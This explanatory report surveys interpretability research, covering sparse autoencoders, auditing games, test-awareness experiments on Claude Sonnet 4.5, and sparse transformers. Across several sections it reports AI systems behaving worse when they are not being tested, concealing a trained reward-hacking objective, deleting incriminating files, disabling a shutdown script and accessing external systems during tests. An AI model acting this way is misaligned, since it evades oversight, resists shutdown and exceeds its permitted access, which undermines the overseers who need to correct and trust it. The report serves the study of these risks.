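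In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the model's middle layer. Some of the features represented famous people, countries, flattery, deception and security holes in code.

One feature responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, and to other mistakes such as dividing by zero, but not to a misspelling in ordinary English. The researchers changed the feature's strength while the model ran. The model reported an error in correct code when they turned it up, and gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without its bug when they turned it down. They also fixed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its usual maximum, and the model began to identify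 itself as the bridge.

These are strong reasons to think that the features are real and that the model uses them. But most of the tests show only that a concept is present when its feature is active. To conclude that a concept is absent because its feature is inactive, we would need to know that the feature is active whenever the concept is present, which Templeton and colleagues found much harder to measure. They did check that the bridge feature responds to the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. A similar check for deception would need a reliable collection of deceptive texts.

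The list was also incomplete. The three autoencoders' reconstructions may have left up to 35% of the variation in the layer's activity unexplained. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so only about 12 million were working. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Chemical elements that people often write about nearly always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not.

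Their rule of thumb, based on such gaps, is that finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take an autoencoder with roughly a billion working features. They add that the autoencoder may still capture a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for New York State could together identify New York City. Such combinations help reconstruct the layer's activity, but someone searching the list of features for "New York City" still won't find it.

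Two weeks later, OpenAI published an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4, which had been its leading language model until shortly before. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that they dropped the penalty on feature strength, which pushes all strengths down, and kept only the k strongest features for each token. They also found ways to keep more features working, and only 7% were inactive.

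This autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss by the kind of measure Bricken and colleagues had used. Gao and colleagues think this figure overstates its quality, because removing all the activity at that point in GPT-4 does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. By the measure they preferred, the autoencoder seems badly incomplete. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicts text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

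| | Largest autoencoder | Coverage | Known or expected gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, one-layer model | 131,072 features | 94.5% of the layer's contribution to the loss | A long tail of rare features |
| Templeton and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million features, about 12 million working | At least 65% of the variation in one layer | About 40% of London boroughs, and rarely mentioned chemical elements |
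| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 | 16 million features, about 15 million working | Performance of a model trained with 10% of the computing | Possibly billions or trillions of features |

The last entry comes from OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the work. In it, OpenAI also concedes that many of the features showed no clear pattern and that its researchers had no good way to check their interpretations.

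Making the list longer may not be enough. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger autoencoders to reach the same accuracy. Their fit to the measured errors is also much better if they assume that some error remains however large the autoencoder gets. They suggest that this error may come from other kinds of structure in the model's activity, or just from noise. If it comes from other structure, the first step of the safety argument is wrong, because not everything the model does comes from features of this kind.

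### What a gap does to the argument

A claim about every feature in a model isn't justified if even one relevant feature is missing. The features people have found may all be harmless, but people can't infer from them what the missing ones do.

An incomplete list of features is much more useful for finding signs of a harmful behaviour than for ruling one out. Suppose a harmful behaviour involves ten features and each has a 60% chance of being on the list. The chance that at least one is listed is about 99.99%, but the chance that all ten are listed is only 0.6%. This assumes that features are missing independently, which is too optimistic. Rare features tend to be missing together, and a behaviour that appears only in unusual situations probably depends on rare features.

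In Goworek's test, for example, Astra's finding was a good reason to distrust the poisoned language model, but finding nothing would have been a much weaker reason to trust it.

Nobody knows how many features are missing, because the total is unknown. Amodei believes that even a small model may have a billion or more concepts. He says over 30 million have been found in Claude 3 Sonnet, which would be about 3% of a billion. However, his count seems to include features that were never active in the test. Counting only the 12 million that were active, the share is closer to 1%.

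These features also come from one layer. OpenAI's autoencoder likewise covered a single point in GPT-4, and the company acknowledged that much more work was needed to learn how the model computes and uses its features.

### Tracing one answer at a time

That further work belongs to the fourth step, tracing the circuits. Templeton and colleagues made a start with the prompt 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels'. They turned off each active feature in turn and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" as the next word. The features for wanting to be alone and for sadness mattered most. Some of the most active features, including one for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be", mattered much less, so a list of the most active features would have explained the answer poorly.

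Anthropic later extended this to whole chains of features. Amodei gives the example of a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". The method has also shown how a model plans ahead for rhymes in a poem. These results are progress on Olah's original question because they show intermediate steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

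However, Amodei says that Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions. Each circuit trace also explains how the model handled just one prompt and, like any explanation of a single answer, could mislead people about how the model answers other questions.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, gives another reason for caution in a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025. Researchers in David Bau's group had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked for directions to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, which suggested that the edit had changed a stored fact.

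Later work showed that the edit had probably added a new fact with a very strong effect on the model's output, without removing the old one. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model output "Rome". Nanda still thinks the original research was valuable, but he uses it to show that several explanations can fit the same result.

The same caution applies to the Golden Gate Bridge experiment. The experiment shows that the feature can make the model talk about the bridge, but setting the feature to ten times its usual maximum may affect the model in ways that the feature normally doesn't. Nanda's example also suggests that developers who make a model seem to forget how to make a bioweapon may only have suppressed the knowledge, and someone with full control of the model could quite easily recover it.

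### Simple probes do better

The field had bet most heavily on sparse autoencoders, but by 2025 they were also disappointing people with more modest uses for them. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, they had fallen short of initial expectations, and simpler techniques called probes had outperformed more complex methods.

To build a probe for harmful requests, researchers label some requests as harmful and others as harmless, then record the model's activity on each. They find the weighted sum of the activity that best separates the two groups, and can then calculate this sum for any new request.

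In the example with three features, a probe for chess needs only the direction (−0.5, −0.87), and its users don't have to know that cats and tax are stored in the same two numbers. A probe also learns from examples of what its users want to detect, while an autoencoder learns to rebuild all of the activity and may split the relevant feature, merge it with another or leave it out. These differences help explain why probes often detect a chosen feature better than autoencoders do.

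The comparison is less damaging to enumerative safety than it sounds, because people can only build probes for things they have thought of and can supply examples of. Gao and colleagues had used probes to check whether their autoencoders contained features for 61 tasks, such as recognising the language of a text, but warned that this relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. A list of features could pass all 61 checks and still lack one that nobody thought to check for, and finding such features was a major reason for making a list.

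But if people already know which danger they want to detect, a probe takes less compute than an autoencoder and is apparently more accurate. That removes much of the practical reason to build huge autoencoders that can't yet list every feature.

### Most problems by 2027

Amodei's essay, written about a year after the Claude 3 Sonnet results, is nevertheless optimistic. He compares the goal to a brain scan that would be highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems, and scan it again. He would bet strongly on reaching this goal within five to ten years. Anthropic had an earlier target, which was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

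Amodei worried that even this might be too late, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work, so he wanted more researchers in the field and rules requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability before releasing a model. He also argued for limits on chip exports to China, so that democratic countries could use part of their lead to advance interpretability. But he opposed making the scans compulsory for now, because it wasn't clear what a law should require.

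Nanda doesn't expect interpretability, or any other branch of safety research, to make people confident that a model isn't deceiving them. One reason, Wiblin suggested, is that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the other 10%, or in the last 1%. Wiblin also pointed out that signs of deception found in past models may look different in a new one. Nanda still thinks that detecting deceptive AI with medium reliability would be extremely helpful if developers combine it with other safeguards.

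Amodei and Nanda disagree less than they seem to. In 2022 Amodei helped develop the idea of checking every feature so that people could say a model would never do something, but the target for 2027 is to detect most problems, and an incomplete list of features might be enough for that. They disagree mainly about how reliable the tools can become in the time available. Amodei saw a realistic path to something like a medical scan. According to Wiblin, Nanda saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding before competition pushes companies to deploy AI at or above human level, and thought the most ambitious version of the research was probably dead.

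The evidence so far favours Nanda on completeness. None of the three autoencoders came close to a full list of features, and estimates of the full list's size range from a billion features to trillions. Researchers can test separately whether the tools can find most problems, using auditing games like those Olah's team played.

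## Audits of language models and the turn to partial understanding

In 2025 Anthropic ran such a game with a language model. Sam Marks and his colleagues trained the model to pursue an objective and hide it, and four teams tried to identify it. A team could win without listing every feature in the model, because it only had to find the hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and release a replica of the model for others to practise on.

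### One hidden objective, four teams

Companies often train language models with a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Reward models have biases. If one overrates any recipe that contains chocolate, a language model can raise its score by adding chocolate to a fish stew, even though people don't want it there.

Marks and his colleagues trained their model on made-up documents about biases of this kind. They also trained it to exploit the biases and hide that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward model, whether or not this helped the user.

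Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, as an AI company's own staff would before a release. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its answers, like many outside auditors. The United Nations University reports that three of the four teams identified the objective. The team without the weights or data failed, although it could in principle have succeeded by asking the right questions.

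UNU gives sparse autoencoders much of the credit because they helped the teams connect the model's odd behaviour to the documents about reward models. An investigator can see which features were active in a strange answer and look for training documents that activate the same ones.

This is a good result for audits, but it is less clear what it shows about interpretability. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, and the unsuccessful team had neither, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* praises the experiment but points out that a small fraction of the training documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the solutions amounted to elaborate ways of searching the data by meaning. If a model picks up a bad objective by accident, there may be no training document that describes it.

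Auditors can also question a model, but direct questions are of little use if someone has trained it to give false answers. Instead, auditors can write the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. They can also have the model write the user's side of the conversation, which can reveal information it leaves out when answering as an assistant. Google DeepMind found that the first technique was the best available for extracting secret knowledge, and it does not involve studying features or circuits.

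One model and four teams are not enough to rank these methods. Anthropic's *AuditBench* extends the game to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours appear in most conversations and others only in particular contexts, and Anthropic trained every model not to reveal its behaviour when asked. With this many models, researchers can measure how often each method finds a planted problem. But planted problems may be easier or harder to find than those that training produces unintentionally.

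### Tests that the model recognised

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* notes that methods from the auditing game informed later audits of models that Anthropic planned to release. Developers describe their tests of a new model in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include tests from mechanistic interpretability, which addressed a problem that ordinary tests could not resolve.

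Honeypots are invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one of them, the model works for a company that has been improperly sharing its techniques with students. A compliance scan is coming, but the model could first delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window, when nothing is logged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any of 100 such scenarios, but in more than 80% of them it remarked that the situation looked like a test. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, two outside evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also found the model much better than earlier ones at recognising tests.

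The model could have got a perfect score by behaving well only when it recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic therefore wanted to know how much of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

Its researchers first compared the finished model with a version from earlier in training. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that had become more active on the tests. Several features related to fake or fictional content were among the ten largest increases. They also exaggerated the difference between the two versions with this formula for the score of each possible next token:

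amplified score = final score + α × (final score − earlier score)

If the final version gives a word a score of 3 and the earlier version gives it 1, setting α to 1 produces an amplified score of 5. The amplified model's answers described the scenarios as tests more frequently, and often did so earlier. This suggests that the final model may detect a test even when its answer doesn't mention one.

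The main experiment suppressed the model's awareness of being tested:

1. Record the model's activity at the end of the sentence "The following is a fictional scenario."
2. Do the same for "The following is a real scenario."
3. Subtract the second record from the first, which gives a direction in the model's activity.
4. Run a honeypot and push the activity the opposite way at every token.

The researchers got four directions from pairs of prompts like this one and another ten from the sparse autoencoder. On the honeypots, suppressing any of the fourteen made the model mention tests less often, but only some of them made it misbehave.

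| Test | How often the model called it a test | Misaligned actions normally | Misaligned actions after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | 0 to about 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Pushing the activity equally hard along ten random features produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain the effect. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios without suppression. In these experiments, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than its predecessor even with its test awareness suppressed. The financial crime scenarios are also reassuring, since Sonnet 4.5 rarely called them a test and never misbehaved in them.

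### What the experiment could not show

Sonnet 4.5 showed misalignment at a rate of about 8% when Anthropic pushed it along the most effective of fourteen directions, at a strength tuned to make the effects as visible as possible without making the model incoherent. The figure is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use, because nobody outside the experiment uses a model with this change. Google DeepMind's summary, that Sonnet 4.5 did in fact show misalignment at about that rate, is therefore stronger than the evidence allows.

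Anthropic also couldn't rule out that a direction combined awareness of tests with good behaviour, so that suppressing one suppressed the other. It thought this unlikely because its pairs of prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. In the scenario with the incriminating files, the altered model deleted them without reasoning about it in writing, which was unusual. Altering the model may simply have made its reasoning worse.

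The researchers took 1,000 answers from the earlier version to see whether the features mattered when nobody interfered. Among the answers that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance, so they explain only a small part of why the model sometimes behaved well and sometimes badly.

The researchers did not know the mechanism either. They note that the model may not have been strategically deceiving anyone, since recognising a test might just remind it of its ethical principles. That would be less sinister than deception, but a model that needs such a reminder could still behave worse in real use without one.

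The study had a limited role in the release. Anthropic chose the model's safety level based on tests for dangerous capabilities. The interpretability results were part of a separate assessment of how the model tends to behave, along with automated audits, outside tests and reports from early users. From all this evidence, Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 was very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet released. It recommended making audits of internal activity a standard part of testing before release, but it also wanted more realistic tests. It wrote that even a perfect understanding of how the model behaves in contrived tests would probably not give enough confidence about how it behaves in the real world.

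Anthropic soon had to discard some evidence for the same reason. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the company declined to publish full results from one set of scenarios. The model had often said the scenarios were tests, and Anthropic expected that it also recognized them as tests at times when it didn't say so.

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use. The model also mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did. This awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly, but Anthropic considered the trend worth watching closely.

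In the 2025 study, researchers tested whether certain representations affected behaviour in invented scenarios. The 2026 finding is broader and a greater problem for testing. If a model's internal activity differs between tests and real use, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence about real use, however many tests the model passes. Researchers can detect that difference without knowing how the model produces it.

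### DeepMind gives up on the whole network

The Sonnet 4.5 study was the main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published in December 2025. The team had once aimed to reverse engineer networks completely. It now wanted to work directly on problems it considered critical to the safety of general AI, using whatever methods solved them.

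One reason was the team's disappointment that, despite real but partial progress, near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach. Sparse autoencoders left persistent errors. Experiments that remove part of a network can mislead because of self-repair, in which other parts compensate for the missing one. Models had also begun to write long chains of reasoning and use tools, which made their behaviour harder to trace to a single pass through the network.

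The other reason was that safety researchers could now observe in models behaviour they had once only imagined, including recognition of tests and hints of scheming. They could also deliberately train such behaviour into a model, as Marks and his colleagues had done, and check their findings against a known answer. Finally, the team wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially within two to five, in case general AI arrived soon.

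Google DeepMind proposes that researchers use proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models, to measure progress towards a more distant goal that the team calls a North Star. For the Sonnet 4.5 study, the distant goal would be to stop future models from acting differently when people test them, and the proxy task would be to suppress this behaviour in one current model. If succeeding at a proxy task would not convince researchers that they were closer to the goal, they need another task.

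The team drew this lesson from its own work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. It had mostly measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity, but couldn't say what practical use a somewhat smaller error would have. It learned more from trying to use them. The autoencoders often did poorly when researchers already knew what they were looking for, as in the comparison with probes, but did better when researchers wanted to discover something unexpected.

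The team's second rule is to try simple methods first, such as changing the prompt, training a probe or reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In one of the team's examples, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer when it learned that asking for the next problem would lead to a shutdown before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even after people had told it to allow the shutdown.

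The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that its apparent attempt to preserve itself came from confusion, because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown had absolute priority, the model always complied. They never examined its internal activity.

A prediction based on the explanation came true, which is better evidence than a plausible story about the model's motives. But the explanation may not apply to other models. Google DeepMind mentions that another group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown when given the clearer instruction.

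The team used to think that looking inside a model was inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour, but no longer does. It now accepts any work that either uses a model's internal activity or tries to explain its behaviour. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment uses internal activity mainly to change what the model does, and the Gemini investigation explains behaviour without looking inside. Neither is mechanistic interpretability as this report has defined it.

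When the team asked itself whether it was just giving up, it answered "Maybe?" It had given up on complete reverse engineering, but not on making general AI safe, and it thought partial understanding could be enough for that. It claimed that one more researcher would probably do more good on practical tasks, but it did not want everyone else to stop seeking a fuller understanding.

### The case for continuing

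Four days later, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal defence of trying to understand networks fully. It compares simple methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, each of which reveals a little but can mislead the programmer. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing and may reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Fuller understanding would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as with the counting and differencing networks, or with a model that might be honest or scheming.

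The second argument is that future AI may be very different from current models. Someone who fixes broken software by switching settings until it works has no idea when it will break again, but someone who knows why the fix works is more likely to anticipate this. Similarly, suppressing a direction may stop working in models after Sonnet 4.5, and researchers who don't know the mechanism might not notice.

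*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* also argues that ambitious work does get feedback. Researchers can explain in words when a feature should be active, replace its real activity with the activity the explanation predicts, and measure how much worse the model becomes. They can also remove everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures devised so far. The post therefore proposes improving scores on weaker measures first and then moving to stronger ones. It cites some progress. Explaining one behaviour took over two dozen components in 2022, and explaining a similarly complex one now takes about half a dozen much smaller components. However, the newer result comes from small models trained to be easier to understand, so the two are hard to compare.

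A commenter on the post replied that full understanding is probably unattainable because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Looking up the relevant part of the model for each question doesn't solve this, because being certain of an answer also requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. An incomplete list of features caused the same difficulty for enumerative safety. The commenter also asked how settling for answers that are more reliable, but not certain, would differ from the pragmatic approach.

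The methods may differ in how easily models can evade them. Another commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that practical tools are limited by the problem Yudkowsky had raised, that training against a detector encourages models to evade it. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade and might let developers fix the cause of a problem. That seems right in principle, but nobody has yet understood a large model well enough to try it.

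A commenter on Google DeepMind's post made a more basic complaint, that nobody can plan the most important scientific breakthroughs by working back from their uses. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. The computer scientist David Bau made a related case at a workshop that month. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the state of interpretability to the changes in Venetian glassmaking in the 17th century.

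DeepMind had already agreed that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs and that part of the field should do it, though its members disagreed about how large that part should be. But it expected such research to attract too many people, because researchers enjoy it. It advised those who follow their curiosity to stop after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and look for a task that tests what they have found. It would allow an extension if the work showed signs of progress. Two weeks is still short for basic science. The Clarity team, for example, spent months on ten curve detectors.

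### Whether scores crowd out understanding

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects more sharply that studying a model's internal activity takes a lot of resources, yet under DeepMind's rules it has to compete with methods that take few and don't look inside the model. Researchers then continue work because it scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. In theory they could keep one score for understanding and another for useful changes to behaviour, but Yogesh argues that the behaviour score would displace the one for understanding.

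Yogesh's example is a family of tools that translate a model's internal activity into sentences. Users cannot trace a sentence back to the part of the activity that led to it, and the tool may describe thoughts the model never had. Yogesh argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the score, and that these tools fail by both standards.

The Sonnet 4.5 study gives this some support. DeepMind considers it a success partly because researchers did not need to understand much. The best tool for suppressing the model's awareness came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it despite years of work on them. But that comparison measures only suppression. A sparse autoencoder had also led researchers to features for fake content, including one they had not picked out by writing a pair of prompts about it. Someone who looked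 only at the suppression scores would miss this and fund less work on sparse autoencoders.

The objection does not hold for all proxy tasks, because some can test understanding itself. Examples include finding a hidden objective and predicting which change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. The Gemini investigation produced an explanation as well as a fix. However, these tasks mostly reward explaining one behaviour. They give researchers little reason to work out the rest of the network, where an unexpected danger would be.

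DeepMind and its critics agree that proxies can go wrong. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* endorses the change of strategy but warns of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable when people optimise for it. Google DeepMind had raised the same problem with the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly state they are about to lie. The detector would do very well on a test of such cases but fail on a model that deceives people strategically. DeepMind proposes that researchers keep trying to break their own proxies and replace them when necessary, which works only if they notice the flaws in time.

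### Words a model is ready to use

Later findings from exploratory research offer one way to judge the argument about curiosity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reported an unusually broad result about how Anthropic's models reason.

They started with a narrow question, which was what a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how activity in a middle layer would affect the words the model might produce now or later:

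1. Take the list of numbers h that a middle layer holds at one token.
2. Calculate how a small change in each number would change the final layer, at that token and at later ones.
3. Average these effects over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives a table of numbers called J.
4. For any new activity h, multiply it by J and convert the result into a score for every token the model knows.
5. Read the tokens with the highest scores.

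The first part of this calculation is

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

where h_final is the activity of the last layer. Averaging separates a general readiness to use a word from an effect that occurs in only one context. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score for "spider" by 2 in every text, while a push in another raises it by 50 in one text and has no effect in the other 999. The averages are 2 and 0.05, so the lens associates the first direction with "spider" much more strongly.

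When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. While it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other examples, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in code or a suspicious search result.

The researchers then found, "rather surprisingly", that the same representations had other roles. The model could bring a concept into this set on request, reason with it and use it in different tasks. Most of the model's features lay outside the set. When they suppressed the set, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning.

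Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the global workspace proposed in neuroscience. According to that theory, information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They claim that the two function similarly, and take no position on whether models have experiences. They also list differences, such as that the models lack the feedback loops the theory relies on in the brain.

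The work has had some outside scrutiny. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discussed it over several rounds with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic before publication. They write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the paper was still changing at the time, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an open model and concludes that the result does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

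This is good evidence that exploration can still produce general findings about large models. No proxy task required finding a workspace, and a team that cared only about detecting lies might have stopped once the lens proved useful for that. But the paper also meets DeepMind's demand for practical tests. In a model trained to please biased reward models, much like the one in the auditing game, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In another that tended to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". When the researchers removed representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" during tests, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that it had otherwise concealed.

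The finding suggested a new way to train models. If a model reasons with things it might say, then changing what it would say when interrupted should also change how it reasons without interruption. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when they stopped it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Removing the new representations undid most of the improvement, which strongly supports their account.

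Lindsey had told Google DeepMind that his team at Anthropic worked in much the same way, exploring until it understood something interesting and using practical tasks mainly to confirm that understanding at the end. Google DeepMind considered the team unusually successful at this but attributed much of its success to good judgement and early access to the newest models. Most researchers don't have that access, so Anthropic's success is weaker evidence that a small university group should work the same way.

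It also falls short of complete reverse engineering. The lens reads only concepts that fit in a single token, unless researchers extend it, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Gurnee and colleagues consider it an approximate and incomplete picture of the workspace, which contains only a small part of what the model represents. Like an incomplete list of features, the lens is therefore better for finding signs of deception than for ruling deception out.

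### Understanding inside a safety case

Developers with several incomplete kinds of evidence need a way to combine them. One candidate is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and researchers are now debating how to apply them to the most capable AI.

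A safety case can support the same conclusion with different arguments. Suppose a company wants to argue that a coding assistant will not send customers' code to strangers. It could argue that the assistant has no internet connection, which requires understanding the network cables and the software around the model, but not the model itself. Or it could argue that the assistant has a connection but wouldn't misuse it, which requires evidence about how the model tends to behave.

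OpenAI had reason to examine the first route in August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber tests. The company responded by isolating its research systems more strictly and tightening their network access and permissions. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. Better isolation can work without anyone knowing why the model went outside its limits, but the developer then has to show that the isolation will hold against a more capable model.

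Interpretability has a larger role in the second route. If the company's evidence is that the assistant behaved well in 10,000 tests, a critic can reply that it may have recognised them as tests. An experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5 would help answer that objection, but the company would also have to report the experiment's weaknesses, such as the possibility that suppression had damaged the model's reasoning.

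Neither route requires explaining the model's mechanism. MIRI's 2014 agenda required understanding precisely why a system should be expected to solve its intended problem. Under Feakins and colleagues' definition, a developer needs a defensible argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer may therefore rely on tests, isolation and a partial reading of the model's activity, if together they support that claim.

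## New attempts to build legible networks

A safety case that combines tests, isolation and a partial reading of a model has to make up for the fact that nobody can follow how the model works. Some researchers would rather make the models themselves easier to understand. Rudin had argued for readable models in high-stakes decisions, MIRI had looked for transparent foundations to replace gradient descent, and Olah had hoped that people would one day design networks deliberately. In more recent projects, researchers still train networks but try to make part of the resulting system legible.

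### Networks with few connections

In an ordinary, or dense, network, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron uses almost all the inputs available to it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero. A neuron with only a few connections cannot easily spread one concept over many other neurons, which leaves less room for superposition.

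These models are transformers, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and its layers read from these lists and write back to them. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, while the other layers work on each token separately.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and added one step to the usual procedure:

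1. Adjust all the weights slightly to predict the next token better.
2. In each table of weights, keep those furthest from zero and set the rest to zero.
3. Repeat, keeping fewer weights as training goes on, until only the target number remains.

In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, and searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each task. They removed a part by freezing it at its average value, so it no longer carried information about the text.

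In one of the tasks, the model has to close a piece of quoted text. Python accepts single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The circuit works in two steps:

1. An early layer computes two numbers for each token. The first is positive for both kinds of opening mark. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the text, an attention layer uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second number from it. A positive number leads to a double mark and a negative number to a single one.

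To search, an attention layer gives each earlier token a score, raises *e* to the power of that score, and divides the result by the total for all earlier tokens to get the token's share of attention. If the opening mark scores 10 and each of 100 ordinary words scores 0, the mark gets over 99% of the attention, so the number the layer copies is almost entirely the mark's.

The full circuit has 12 nodes (neurons or single numbers that a layer reads or writes) and 9 connections between them. The model still did the task nearly perfectly when the researchers froze everything else, and its performance collapsed when they removed only the circuit. But the circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and closing quotes uses only 9 of them. Some nodes also respond to other things in the training data. The researchers are confident about how the model closes quotes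 on this task, but they don't claim to know everything those components do.

A second circuit led to a more useful discovery. When a Python list contains another list, the model must close either one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and closes two brackets if the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. In a text of ten tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model answers correctly. But two opening brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model closes one bracket when it should close two.

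Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit, and the complete model did fail on long lists. Dense models of similar ability also failed on them. The researchers also got the sparse model to close two brackets on a simple list by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment. Fox had wanted a design theory to predict failures in this way, but Gao and colleagues made their prediction after the system was built.

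The researchers measured the benefit of sparsity by comparing sparse and dense models that predicted code equally well. On average, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. At a fixed size, a sparser model is easier to read but less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both readability and capability, though the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability.

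A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense model of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. The team also needed about a day of a researcher's work to interpret each of three circuits, which it had chosen because they looked simple. It only partly understood the third, which tracks a variable's type.

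*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models. Olah's team reached that level of detail only for a few families of neurons.

A sparse model is therefore legible down to its weights, at least for simple behaviour. Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviour in a more capable model to involve extremely large circuits even if everything goes well, and people may need AI to make sense of them. Muehlhauser's question about 100,000 rules applies to these circuits too. Gao and colleagues also allow that some behaviour may have no simple description.

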